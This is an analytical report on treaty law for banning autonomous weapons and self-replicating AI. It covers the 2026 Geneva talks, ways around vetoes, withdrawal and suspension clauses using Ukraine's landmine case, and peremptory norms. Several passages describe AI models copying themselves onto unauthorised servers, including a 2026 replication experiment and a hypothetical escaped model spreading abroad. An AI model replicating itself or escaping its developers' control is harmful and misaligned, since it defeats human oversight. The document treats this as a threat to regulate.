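Accounts differ on how far Russia acted alone. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others were behind Russia. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, also lists the United States and Israel as opponents. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni,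 spoke only of "some delegations" that disliked the word "negotiate".

These accounts are compatible. When one state refuses openly, others that share its view can stay quiet, and under a consensus rule no one can tell how many would have voted no. The United States was hardly neutral, since it had voted no in New York three weeks earlier.

### What the new mandate allows

The parties agreed that the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The instrument will cover applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. Anews reports that the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

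*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners found the outcome disappointing, while Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed it as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed".

The Swiss view has some merit. The experts' task has moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument. The fight over "elaborate" was also partly symbolic. The 2021 mandate had used the same verb, and in 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution telling a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which became a binding treaty.

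The important difference is that the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the weapons experts don't know what they are writing. They may spend much of the two years arguing about each "shall" and "should", as they did in September. The states that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 can refuse a treaty recommendation in 2028, and then block a protocol if they lose patience. Meanwhile, anyone who proposes talks elsewhere will hear that the Geneva talks should have time to finish.

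### Getting around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. As Stop Killer Robots describes it, one or more parties send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the convention.

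By August 2026, the campaign counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the experts' text, one more than Article 8 requires. The seven states behind the one-year proposal could submit a request at any time. But the 66 parties declared their support before the late cuts to the text in September, and they did not promise to bypass Russia and the United States. If two of them dropped out and nobody replaced them, the request would fail.

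Article 8 offers a way around a blocked negotiating mandate, but it may also let a single state veto the final text. It requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which was adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters could argue that this refers to the formal procedure and does not require unanimity. Opponents would attend and argue the opposite.

A General Assembly mandate would avoid that problem, and Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum before the conference. Enough states would probably vote for some kind of process. However, both recent resolutions direct the work to the CCW, and some of the governments behind them might hesitate to set up a rival process while the Geneva experts still have a mandate. A separate conference called by Austria, Brazil or another willing host would need fewer supporters. Stop Killer Robots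 has no strong preference about which route states take, as long as they start.

### Treaties without the main military powers

The usual objection to these alternatives is that the United States, Russia and China would not join, so the treaty would restrain only countries that were not the problem. The landmine ban is the best test of this objection because all three stayed out of it.

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and its supporters also credit it with shaming countries outside the treaty into restraint. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and open international trade in them nearly stopped. The treaty can't explain all of this, since the United States suspended its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The cluster munitions ban seems to have affected industry in the United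 States, which never joined it. When the manufacturer Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, it cited the political climate as well as falling orders.

States outside the landmine and cluster munition treaties abandoned restraint when they thought they needed the weapons. Russia has laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the landmine treaty. Several European members have since withdrawn from that treaty.

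But a treaty that included the great powers did not restrain them much better. In 2005 Russia joined the CCW's amended protocol on mines, a weaker text adopted by consensus, and Ukraine accuses Russia of ignoring its restrictions.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than mines or cluster munitions. Armies had used both for decades and could often do without them, but they are still discovering what autonomous weapons can do. Stigma also works best on weapons that people recognise. A bank can refuse to lend to a company that makes cluster bombs, but it is harder to shun a drone maker whose product becomes autonomous with a software update.

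A strong treaty without the main powers would therefore do little to stop them from using these weapons in a major war. It could still reduce exports and production among its members, and it would complicate American planning if many NATO allies joined, because allied officers would need to know which joint operations they could lawfully support. The alternative on offer is whatever Russia and the United States will allow, and if that resembles the September elements, the two countries would have to change almost nothing. On this evidence, supporters of a ban have more to gain from a text adopted by vote, even if they first wait for 2028 to show that they tried.

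### Forums for a ban on self-replication

The CCW would be a poor place to negotiate a ban on self-replicating AI. A protocol there might cover an army that releases a self-spreading agent as a weapon, but not a company that loses control of one.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every government, but it is a forum for discussion and ends in a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated text. It also excludes military AI, so it might not cover a self-replicating agent run by an intelligence agency. Its companion scientific panel may be more useful for now, because its 40 experts could at least propose a definition of a separate, unauthorised copy. The talks on autonomous weapons might have gone faster if states had agreed at the outset on a description of those weapons.

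A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers. In September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announced terms do not limit replication. The incident channel could still matter, because if a copy of an AI system spread from an American server to a Chinese one, each government would want an explanation before it assumed an attack.

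A rule on self-replicating AI could begin as an agreement among a few states, though the United States and China would first have to want one. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water began this way. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled it largely among themselves and then opened it to all states. More than 100 joined, but France and China did not.

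The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is further from a treaty. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a promise to self-police through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and binds no government, and none of those measures forbids a system to copy itself. Each company could choose whether to have its auditor check for replication risks.

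The 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime may be a better starting point than any of the AI forums for a ban on deliberately releasing self-spreading agents. It requires its parties to criminalise breaking into computers, which covers much of what such an agent would do, and it allows for additional protocols. It already works by making states pass and enforce domestic laws, which suits the duty to prevent replication. A protocol could also criminalise the deliberate release of an agent that rents its servers legitimately instead of breaking into computers. It would do less about a model that escapes without anyone intending it.

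A conference of willing states is less promising for this ban if it includes neither the United States nor China, because it could not bind most of the companies concerned. But copies need computers to run on, and in the 2026 replication experiment some of them ran outside both countries. A group of states with large data centres could agree to make cloud providers check for unauthorised copies and shut them down, whoever built the model. They could also require companies to prove they have taken adequate precautions before selling AI systems in their markets, much as the Beijing scientists proposed. Neither measure would require US consent, though American cloud companies own many of the data centres and might object.

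## Treaty clauses that stop states suspending or leaving a ban

A state that joins a ban can still avoid its obligations by suspending the ban in an emergency, pleading military necessity, excluding parts of the treaty when joining, citing another state's breach, arguing that circumstances have changed, or giving notice and leaving. Drafters can write a clause against each of these, and existing treaties offer models of varying strength.

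| Treaty | Emergencies | Reservations | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture (1984) | No emergency justifies torture, including war | No general ban | One year's notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992) | Applies "under any circumstances" | None to its articles | 90 days' notice, if a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | Applies "under any circumstances" | None | Six months' notice with reasons, but no effect while the state is at war |
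| CCW (1980) | Written for war, with no clause on suspension | No clause | One year's notice, but no effect during armed conflict or occupation |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Governments may suspend some rights, but never the ban on torture | No clause | No clause |

### Emergencies and military necessity

Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture is the clearest model for a ban that holds in emergencies. It rejects every justification for torture, including war, the threat of war, political instability and "any other public emergency". Article 31 lets a state leave the convention on a year's notice, though other rules of international law would still forbid it to torture. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend parts of it but has no withdrawal clause.

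Weapons treaties use shorter wording, such as the promise in the Chemical Weapons Convention "never under any circumstances" to develop, hold or use the weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic say in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025) that the landmine treaty's drafters took the phrase from that convention, and that its established meaning covers armed conflict as well as peace.

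Some rules of war allow a separate plea of military necessity. The 1907 Hague Regulations, for example, forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Where a rule has no such exception, a commander cannot add one. General international law also has a narrow plea of necessity for states in grave and imminent peril, but the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility exclude that plea where the obligation itself rules it out, as a ban that applies "under any circumstances" should.

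The hardest case is a state fighting for its survival. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. The drafters of a ban on autonomous weapons could avoid the same doubt by stating in the text that the ban applies even in self-defence.

### Reservations

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others joined on condition that it would no longer bind them against an enemy that broke it. These reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. The threat of retaliation may have helped to keep gas off Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, but it also gave every army a reason to stockpile it. The Chemical Weapons Convention ended this arrangement among its members by forbidding reservations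 to its articles. Article 19 of the landmine treaty also forbids reservations.

The CCW has no clause barring reservations, so states can make them within the Vienna Convention's general limits. When the United States joined the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Several European governments objected. A state could plausibly make a similar reservation to a protocol on autonomous weapons, because defenders of these weapons already claim that they are more precise.

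A no-reservations clause does not stop governments from announcing how they interpret a treaty, as Turkey did with the Geneva elements in September 2026. The Vienna Convention treats such a statement as a reservation if it is meant to exclude or change the legal effect of a term, whatever the government calls it. In practice, though, the other parties would have to notice that a statement does this and object.

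### Enemies that break the ban or never joined it

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may allow parties to suspend a treaty if another party commits a "material" breach. In the text reproduced by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states, a breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. The other parties can then suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend it alone if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, because a country that secretly builds a forbidden weapon threatens every country that has given it up.

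Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character. One government's torture, for example, does not entitle another to torture in return. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably qualify. A ban on manufacturing them is less certain to, because it protects people only indirectly. A ban on self-replicating AI would be the least likely to qualify, since it would look more like a safety rule for a technology than a humanitarian treaty. Its drafters should not rely on the exception but can write their own rules on breach into the treaty, as Article 60(4) allows.

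A member can't use Article 60 to suspend a ban because of what a non-member does, since a non-member has no treaty obligation to break. Under Article 7 of the CCW, if one side in a war has not joined a protocol, the members involved remain bound only towards each other, unless the outsider accepts and applies the rules. If Russia stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, a member fighting Russia could therefore argue that the protocol didn't bind it in that war. The landmine treaty contains no such limit, so its members must obey the ban even when fighting an enemy that lays mines.

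### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the landmine treaty

Ukraine was in this position after Russia, which is outside the treaty, invaded in 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports the ministry's view that Russia's mass use of mines created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence. Under Article 20, a withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended, so Ukraine turned to suspension, which the treaty does not mention. In parliament, 299 of the 334 members present voted for it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*.

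Ukraine submitted a one-sentence notice of suspension on 18 July 2025 and dated the suspension from the day before. The notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article.

A draft Ukrainian law based its reasoning on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state suspend or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban in reliance on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States committed not to use force against it.

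Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reply that any state joining a treaty about a weapon of war must expect that it might one day be at war. They also cite Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which leaves the effects of an outbreak of hostilities outside the Convention. This removes the legal basis Ukraine chose, but it doesn't by itself prove that the landmine treaty continues in wartime. The treaty's own wording is better evidence of that.

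The Geneva law professor Robert Kolb, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), has more sympathy for Ukraine's argument. He points out that the legal test is whether the parties foresaw the change, which is easier for Ukraine to pass than a test of whether they could have foreseen it. They may not have considered a war of aggression by a neighbour free to use mines. But he also notes that no international tribunal has accepted a plea of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. Ukraine's biggest difficulty is probably the requirement that the change radically transform its obligations. The war has made the duty not to use mines much harder to bear, but it has not changed the duty itself.

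Kolb also considers the argument that a state that may withdraw from a treaty should be able to take the milder step of suspending it. Ukraine's suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, including the wait until the end of the war. He concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty with immediate effect in any case, because the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties and give them time to object, which must be at least three months except in cases of special urgency.

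Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October, the day before the three months ended. Norway and Colombia followed, and Ireland objected to Ukraine directly. In December the treaty's members met and affirmed that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity, welcomed the decision in *States Parties Affirm*, saying that accepting a suspension would have opened "a back door" in wartime.

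The decision settled the law for most practical purposes, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drone. The decision still has some value, because Ukraine must still clear mined land and destroy its stocks, and other members can hold it to these duties after the war. But a government that believes its survival is at stake may break a treaty it cannot lawfully suspend.

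### Leaving by notice

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the landmine treaty on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect at the end of December, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to *Five states' withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to weaken European security* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. These were the first withdrawals since the treaty entered into force in 1999. The other members could only express regret, because all five states had followed Article 20 and none was at war.

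Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which reports the findings of the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor. Finland had destroyed about a million mines while it was a member of the treaty. The treaty had 162 members after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined over roughly the same period, but none of those three faces a threat from the Russian army.

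The wartime clause worked as its drafters intended, but it also gave threatened countries a reason to leave early. A government that waits until it is under attack cannot get out, as Ukraine found, so the cautious choice is to leave in peacetime. A longer notice period would weaken this incentive somewhat, because a government would have to predict a war further in advance. The CCW's withdrawal clause, which also covers its protocols, already requires a year's notice. Unless a protocol on autonomous weapons expressly excluded that clause, any member could leave the protocol on a year's notice without giving a reason.

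The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and requires it to explain what those events are. Similar clauses in two other arms treaties did little to restrain governments that were determined to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons, even though many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

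Drafters could also omit a withdrawal clause and rely on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which presumes, with narrow exceptions, that states then cannot leave. The best-known test involved the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In August 1997 North Korea became the first state to try to withdraw from it (Evatt, *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*). The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, responded with *General Comment 26* (1997), which applied Article 56 and held that states cannot leave. Among other reasons, the Committee noted that the drafters had put an exit clause in the Covenant's optional protocol but not in the Covenant itself, and held that the rights belong to the people who live in a country, whatever its government later decides. The Committee's comments do not bind states, but North Korea submitted another report to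 it in 2000.

This reasoning would not apply well to either ban. A weapons treaty mainly restrains governments and does not give people rights in the same way. Most modern arms treaties also have an exit clause, so if a ban had none, a government could argue that a right to leave was implied, while its opponents would argue that the omission was deliberate. If states want a permanent ban, they should state in the treaty that no party may withdraw.

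### Whether a permanent ban would lose members

Strict exit rules may deter states from joining. Kolb raises this worry about the landmine treaty, because countries could fear having to fight a war under a ban that does not bind their enemy. The worry is reasonable, since Finland and Poland joined only in 2012 and it is hard to believe that either would have joined if it could never leave. Their membership still had some value, because both destroyed their stockpiles and made no new mines for more than a decade.

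The number of parties to existing treaties doesn't settle whether states would join a ban they could not leave. More than 170 states have joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which does not allow withdrawal but lets them suspend some rights and make reservations. Many probably gave no thought to leaving when they joined. More than 190 have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows withdrawal but not reservations. That may show that states will accept tight rules on a weapon if they can still leave, although many of the members never had chemical weapons to give up.

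*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July workshop paper that surveys eight treaty regimes, covers the problem for AI most fully. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. The cap would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could leave during the term only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice.

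Finke bases the four months on how fast a rival might catch up. He imagines that a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest builder so far has completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a member that left at once could stay ahead. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

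Finke bases that recommendation partly on the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. But after a minimum term of about 14 years, any party could end the whole treaty with two years' notice, and Japan did so. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a long fixed term than for a permanent ban. It also suggests that one country's departure should not end an agreement for everyone else.

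The paper is more persuasive on why letting states leave can help compliance. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs, especially if nobody can physically stop them. Ukraine fits this description. But being able to leave did not preserve the ban in Poland either, since Poland will have its mines lawfully. The main difference is that Ukraine still has treaty obligations that its partners can invoke.

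### An exit for a ban on self-replicating AI

A cap on computing power rules out more useful AI systems as their training needs grow, so it makes sense to give the cap an expiry date. Finke suggests that limits on specific capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need conditions for relaxing them because they address the danger directly. This is doubtful for a ban on the capability itself, which would rule out more ordinary agents each year. The argument is much stronger for a ban on copying without permission, because there is little legitimate need to put an AI system on someone else's computer without consent, and that need will be no greater in 2036.

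The technical details of such a ban will age even if the basic rule does not. For example, the required method for testing whether a model can break into servers might be out of date before the treaty enters into force. If these details are in the main text, governments will have a fair excuse to leave once the details become absurd. It would be better to put the prohibition in the main text, and the tests, minimum precautions and technical definitions in an annex that the parties can revise quickly.

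The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex listing chemicals that require particular controls, and in 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents without renegotiating the ban. Members can approve some changes by not objecting within 90 days, although one objection sends the matter to a full meeting. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for every party, including those that voted no. A majority rule would suit AI better, because one state could otherwise keep an obsolete definition in force. But the United States and China might not accept a rule that let smaller countries outvote them.

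Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on superintelligence favours the large powers. It lets the parties change its technical thresholds after it enters into force, and it requires the consent of only a small number of states, starting with the United States and China. Changes would be quick, but other countries would have to accept rules written by the two governments with the most to gain from loose ones. A workable compromise for the replication ban might require a two-thirds vote that includes both governments. The old annex should stay in force until the parties adopt a new one, so that a deadlock does not suspend the ban.

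Withdrawal also poses an unusual problem for a ban on self-replicating AI, because copies of a model can keep running after the country it came from has left the treaty. Suppose a laboratory's model escapes in March, the laboratory's government leaves the treaty in April, and copies appear on foreign servers in June. The Vienna Convention preserves obligations that arose before a state left, but lawyers could argue about whether those include finding and shutting down copies that nobody knew about when it left, so the treaty should state that they do.

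The notice period for withdrawal should depend on how long other countries need to secure their servers and move sensitive systems away from providers in the departing state, not on construction times. A company can start a replicating agent on existing computers within hours, so four months' notice would give those countries no head start. A year would be more useful, although it would not make them safe.

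The landmine treaty's wartime delay would address the wrong emergency for this ban. Finke expects that a state claiming changed circumstances would most plausibly argue that an outsider was about to build more advanced AI than the members had. Kolb's point about foreseen changes suggests listing the likely excuses in the treaty. A government could hardly claim that nobody foresaw a rival's progress if it had signed a text that described it.

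### Model clauses and their cost in members

The table lists a few clauses for the two bans. The last column gives rough estimates based on how states have treated older agreements.

| Way out | Model clause | Likely cost in membership |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, necessity or self-defence | "This prohibition applies under all circumstances, including public emergency, armed conflict and self-defence." | Low for most states, but high for those that expect an invasion |
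| Reservations | "No party may make a reservation to this treaty or its annexes." | Moderate; the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty after failing to get exceptions |
| Breach or an enemy outside the treaty | "Neither a breach by one party nor the conduct of a non-party releases any other party." | High among neighbours of a hostile power that has not joined |
| Changed circumstances | "The parties foresee war, technical progress and a rival's advantage, and shall not invoke them to suspend or leave." | Low by itself, as tribunals already reject nearly all such claims |
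| Withdrawal from the weapons ban | "A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, with reasons, but not while it is engaged in armed conflict." | Low, since CCW members already accept similar terms |
| Withdrawal from the self-replication ban | "A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but must still help to find and shut down copies that originated under its jurisdiction." | Moderate, because the duty has no end date |
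| Outdated definitions of self-replication | "The parties may revise the technical annex by a two-thirds vote." | High for the United States and China unless each has a veto |
| Any withdrawal (alternative to both withdrawal clauses) | "No party may withdraw from this treaty." | Very high; probably most major military and AI powers |

If negotiators have to make a concession to countries like Finland and Poland, letting members withdraw in peacetime with a year's notice is better than letting them retaliate with banned weapons. The notice period gives a country's neighbours time to try to persuade it to stay. A right to retaliate would give every member a reason to build and store autonomous weapons from the day the ban took effect.

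## Whether either ban could become a peremptory norm

Finland and Poland could leave the landmine treaty, but no state can withdraw from a peremptory norm, which binds even states that never signed a ban. Only a peremptory norm could bind Russia or the United States to a weapons ban they had objected to from the start. Neither ban has this status today. Peremptory norms may already forbid some of what the weapons ban would cover, but that part of the ban would add the least to existing law. The ban on self-replicating AI is not yet a rule of international law.

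### The test

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law that states "as a whole" accept and recognise as allowing no derogation. Only a later norm of the same rank can change it. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of conclusions by a UN body of legal experts, divides this definition into two criteria and requires evidence for both.

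The norm must first belong to general international law, meaning it applies to all states with equal force. Most peremptory norms began as custom. The International Law Commission accepts that a treaty provision or a general principle of law could also be the basis, but it found little practice to support either. A treaty alone will usually not meet this requirement because it binds only its parties.

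States must then accept that the norm allows no derogation, which is separate from accepting it as law. States accept as law, for example, that foreign ships may pass peacefully through their coastal waters, but nobody thinks two neighbours would violate a higher law by agreeing on different rules for each other's ships.

This acceptance has to come from "a very large and representative majority" of states. To be representative, the majority must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. The views of campaigners, scientists and companies can provide context, but only states' acceptance counts. The signatures on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, including those of Nobel laureates, therefore bring neither ban closer to peremptory status.

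Two court decisions that the Commission cites show how demanding the test is. In *Buell v. Mitchell*, a US appeals court held that abolition of the death penalty had not become a peremptory norm. Only 61 countries, about 32% of the total, had abolished it completely, and the court did not find even a customary rule. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that the prohibition of torture was a peremptory norm. It relied on instruments of universal scope, the domestic law of almost all states, and governments' regular denunciations of torture.

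An annex to the conclusions lists eight norms that the Commission had previously called peremptory, including the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, and "the basic rules of international humanitarian law". The list is not exhaustive, so a new ban could still qualify. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Commission compiled it from earlier work without applying its own test and did not define what each norm covers. In a 2022 debate among states, one delegate said the list needed further detailed analysis, according to a United Nations summary record. Tladi (2024), the lawyer who led the Commission's work, reports in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* that the General Assembly could not agree on the conclusions in 2022 and deferred them.

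The list includes no ban on a particular weapon, not even the widely accepted ban on chemical weapons. That ban may still be peremptory, but its absence from the list suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons would be far from gaining peremptory status.

A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can remain exempt from it, but it loses that exemption if the rule becomes peremptory, because peremptory norms apply to all states. However, the International Law Commission notes that objections from several states may show that the international community as a whole has not accepted the norm as peremptory. Russia alone probably could not stop a weapons ban from becoming peremptory, but Russia, the United States and a few others together might.

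### Deriving the weapons ban from existing norms

Supporters could avoid this problem by showing that autonomous weapons already violate a norm that nobody may set aside. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell makes this kind of argument in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*. She holds that the prohibition on the use of force and the fundamental principles of humanitarian law are peremptory norms of natural law, the moral principles that hold whether or not governments agree. In her view, new treaties, customs and reinterpretations cannot weaken them.

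O'Connell argues that weapons that learn will break these norms in ways nobody can foresee. Someone might program a weapon to target members of the Islamic State, and it might learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian government also calls them terrorists and much of the data about the two groups looks alike. Such a weapon might even start an armed conflict. Even if engineers made these weapons predictable, O'Connell would still object that a machine has no conscience. She compares killing by autonomous weapon to the robotic slaughter of cattle, in which nobody's conscience is engaged at the moment of death.

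The appeal to natural law has precedent. The Holy See's *UNGA 77*, a statement to the General Assembly's legal committee, recalls that its delegation supported peremptory norms at a 1968 conference partly to bring natural law into written law. But at the same conference, states added a requirement that the international community accept a norm as peremptory, which the Commission's 1966 draft had not contained. A government that rejects natural law can therefore ask for evidence of acceptance. O'Connell can largely provide this evidence for her starting points, since the Commission's list includes the prohibition of aggression and the basic rules of humanitarian law.

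Her argument is weaker when she applies those norms to the weapons. She describes weapons that roam without regard to time, place or human oversight and can override their original limits by learning. These resemble the weapons China calls unacceptable, and using one among civilians would almost certainly violate the basic rules of humanitarian law. But a ship's anti-missile gun with fixed software is also an autonomous weapon, and it does none of these things. Also, owning a weapon that might someday start a war is not an act of aggression merely because of that risk.

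O'Connell's standard for lawful human control is also stricter than most supporters of a ban would want. She endorses the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's conditions that people must understand the situation around a specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes and abort, and have time to deliberate. She acknowledges that this amounts to a ban on autonomous systems. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has no time to deliberate, so her peremptory ban would seem to cover the defensive systems that the campaigners' and Red Cross's proposals would allow.

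An argument from human dignity can be more selective. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that armies violate dignity, and therefore international law, when they delegate complex, value-based judgements to machines. He still thinks some uses of autonomous weapons can be lawful, and regards their speed as a greater threat than their autonomy because it leaves people no opportunity to reason. His reasoning would rule out a drone that has to weigh civilian lives in a crowded town more readily than a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. But dignity is not on the Commission's list, so showing that the resulting prohibition is peremptory would still require evidence that states regard it as non-derogable.

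Suppose two allies agree by treaty that each may send drones into a shared border zone to shoot anything that moves, although villagers live there. The treaty would conflict with the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and would be void if that duty is peremptory, as it probably is. Now suppose the allies evacuate the zone and allow the drones to attack only enemy infantry, with reliable safeguards for soldiers who surrender. This treaty would break none of the basic rules, yet the Red Cross would ban the drones because they target people. Existing peremptory norms therefore support the prohibitions that restate humanitarian law, but give little support to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would change that law most.

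### The Martens clause and the right to life

Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons fail both parts of the Martens clause. It said they offend the principles of humanity because machines lack compassion, and the public conscience because opinion surveys, experts and many governments oppose them. Human Rights Watch also adds a middle reading of the clause to the narrow and broad ones. It comes from the jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought that humanity and public conscience should guide the interpretation of other rules in cases of doubt. On Cassese's reading, a court would resolve doubts about an autonomous weapon in favour of protecting people, but it would still need another rule to interpret.

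Even if the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself, as the broad reading holds, states would also have to accept that illegality as non-derogable for the ban to be peremptory. Much of the evidence of public conscience comes from surveys and expert opinion, which do not count as acceptance by states. Russia accepts human control but opposes any new prohibition, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in treating governments' support for human control as effectively equivalent to support for a ban on weapons that lack it. In July 2018 only 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should adopt a treaty, so its argument is better read as a reason to create a ban than as proof that a peremptory one exists.

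Human rights law offers another route because the right to life is non-derogable under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to Human Rights Watch, the Human Rights Committee recommended in General Comment 36 that states not develop and operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life.

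The word "unless" makes this a conditional recommendation, so a government could accept it in full and claim that its weapon met the condition. The comment is also non-binding, and the Commission gives expert bodies less weight than courts when deciding whether a norm is peremptory.

A treaty right can also be non-derogable without being peremptory. The Covenant never lets a government suspend the rule against imprisoning people for failing to fulfil a contract, but hardly anyone ranks that rule with the prohibition of genocide. The Committee explained in a 2001 comment that some rights are non-derogable because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. It did describe the right to life as peremptory, and that view is easy to defend. However, the right protects people from *arbitrary* killing, and in war humanitarian law largely determines what is arbitrary. Whether the right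 prohibits a particular weapon in war therefore depends largely on whether the weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

This route is more promising for policing, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not interpret subtle behaviour or calm a suspect well enough to ensure that killing is a last resort. Better technology might weaken that claim, but the legal standard for police is much stricter than the one for soldiers. However, the Geneva talks concern armed conflict, so the best human rights argument for a ban applies mainly to weapons outside their scope.

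### Building a new norm from practice and belief

If existing norms do not yield the whole ban, states would have to create a new norm. They would first need a customary rule, which takes both practice and a belief that the law requires it. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice said that this practice should include states whose interests are specially affected. Major military powers would claim to be specially affected by a weapons ban, and countries where armies might use the weapons could reasonably claim the same. Even so, a general practice of restraint would be hard to find while the main developers were building and deploying the weapons.

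It would also be hard to show that states believe such a norm exists. The 163 states that voted for negotiations in October 2026 did not declare that autonomous weapons were already illegal, and calling for a new rule may even imply that the rule does not yet exist. Declaring that no two states could ever agree to permit the weapons would be a further step. The International Law Commission says that anyone weighing a resolution should consider explanations of votes as well as the votes. Turkey's statement that the Geneva elements create no new legal standards would count against the norm, even though Turkey joined the consensus.

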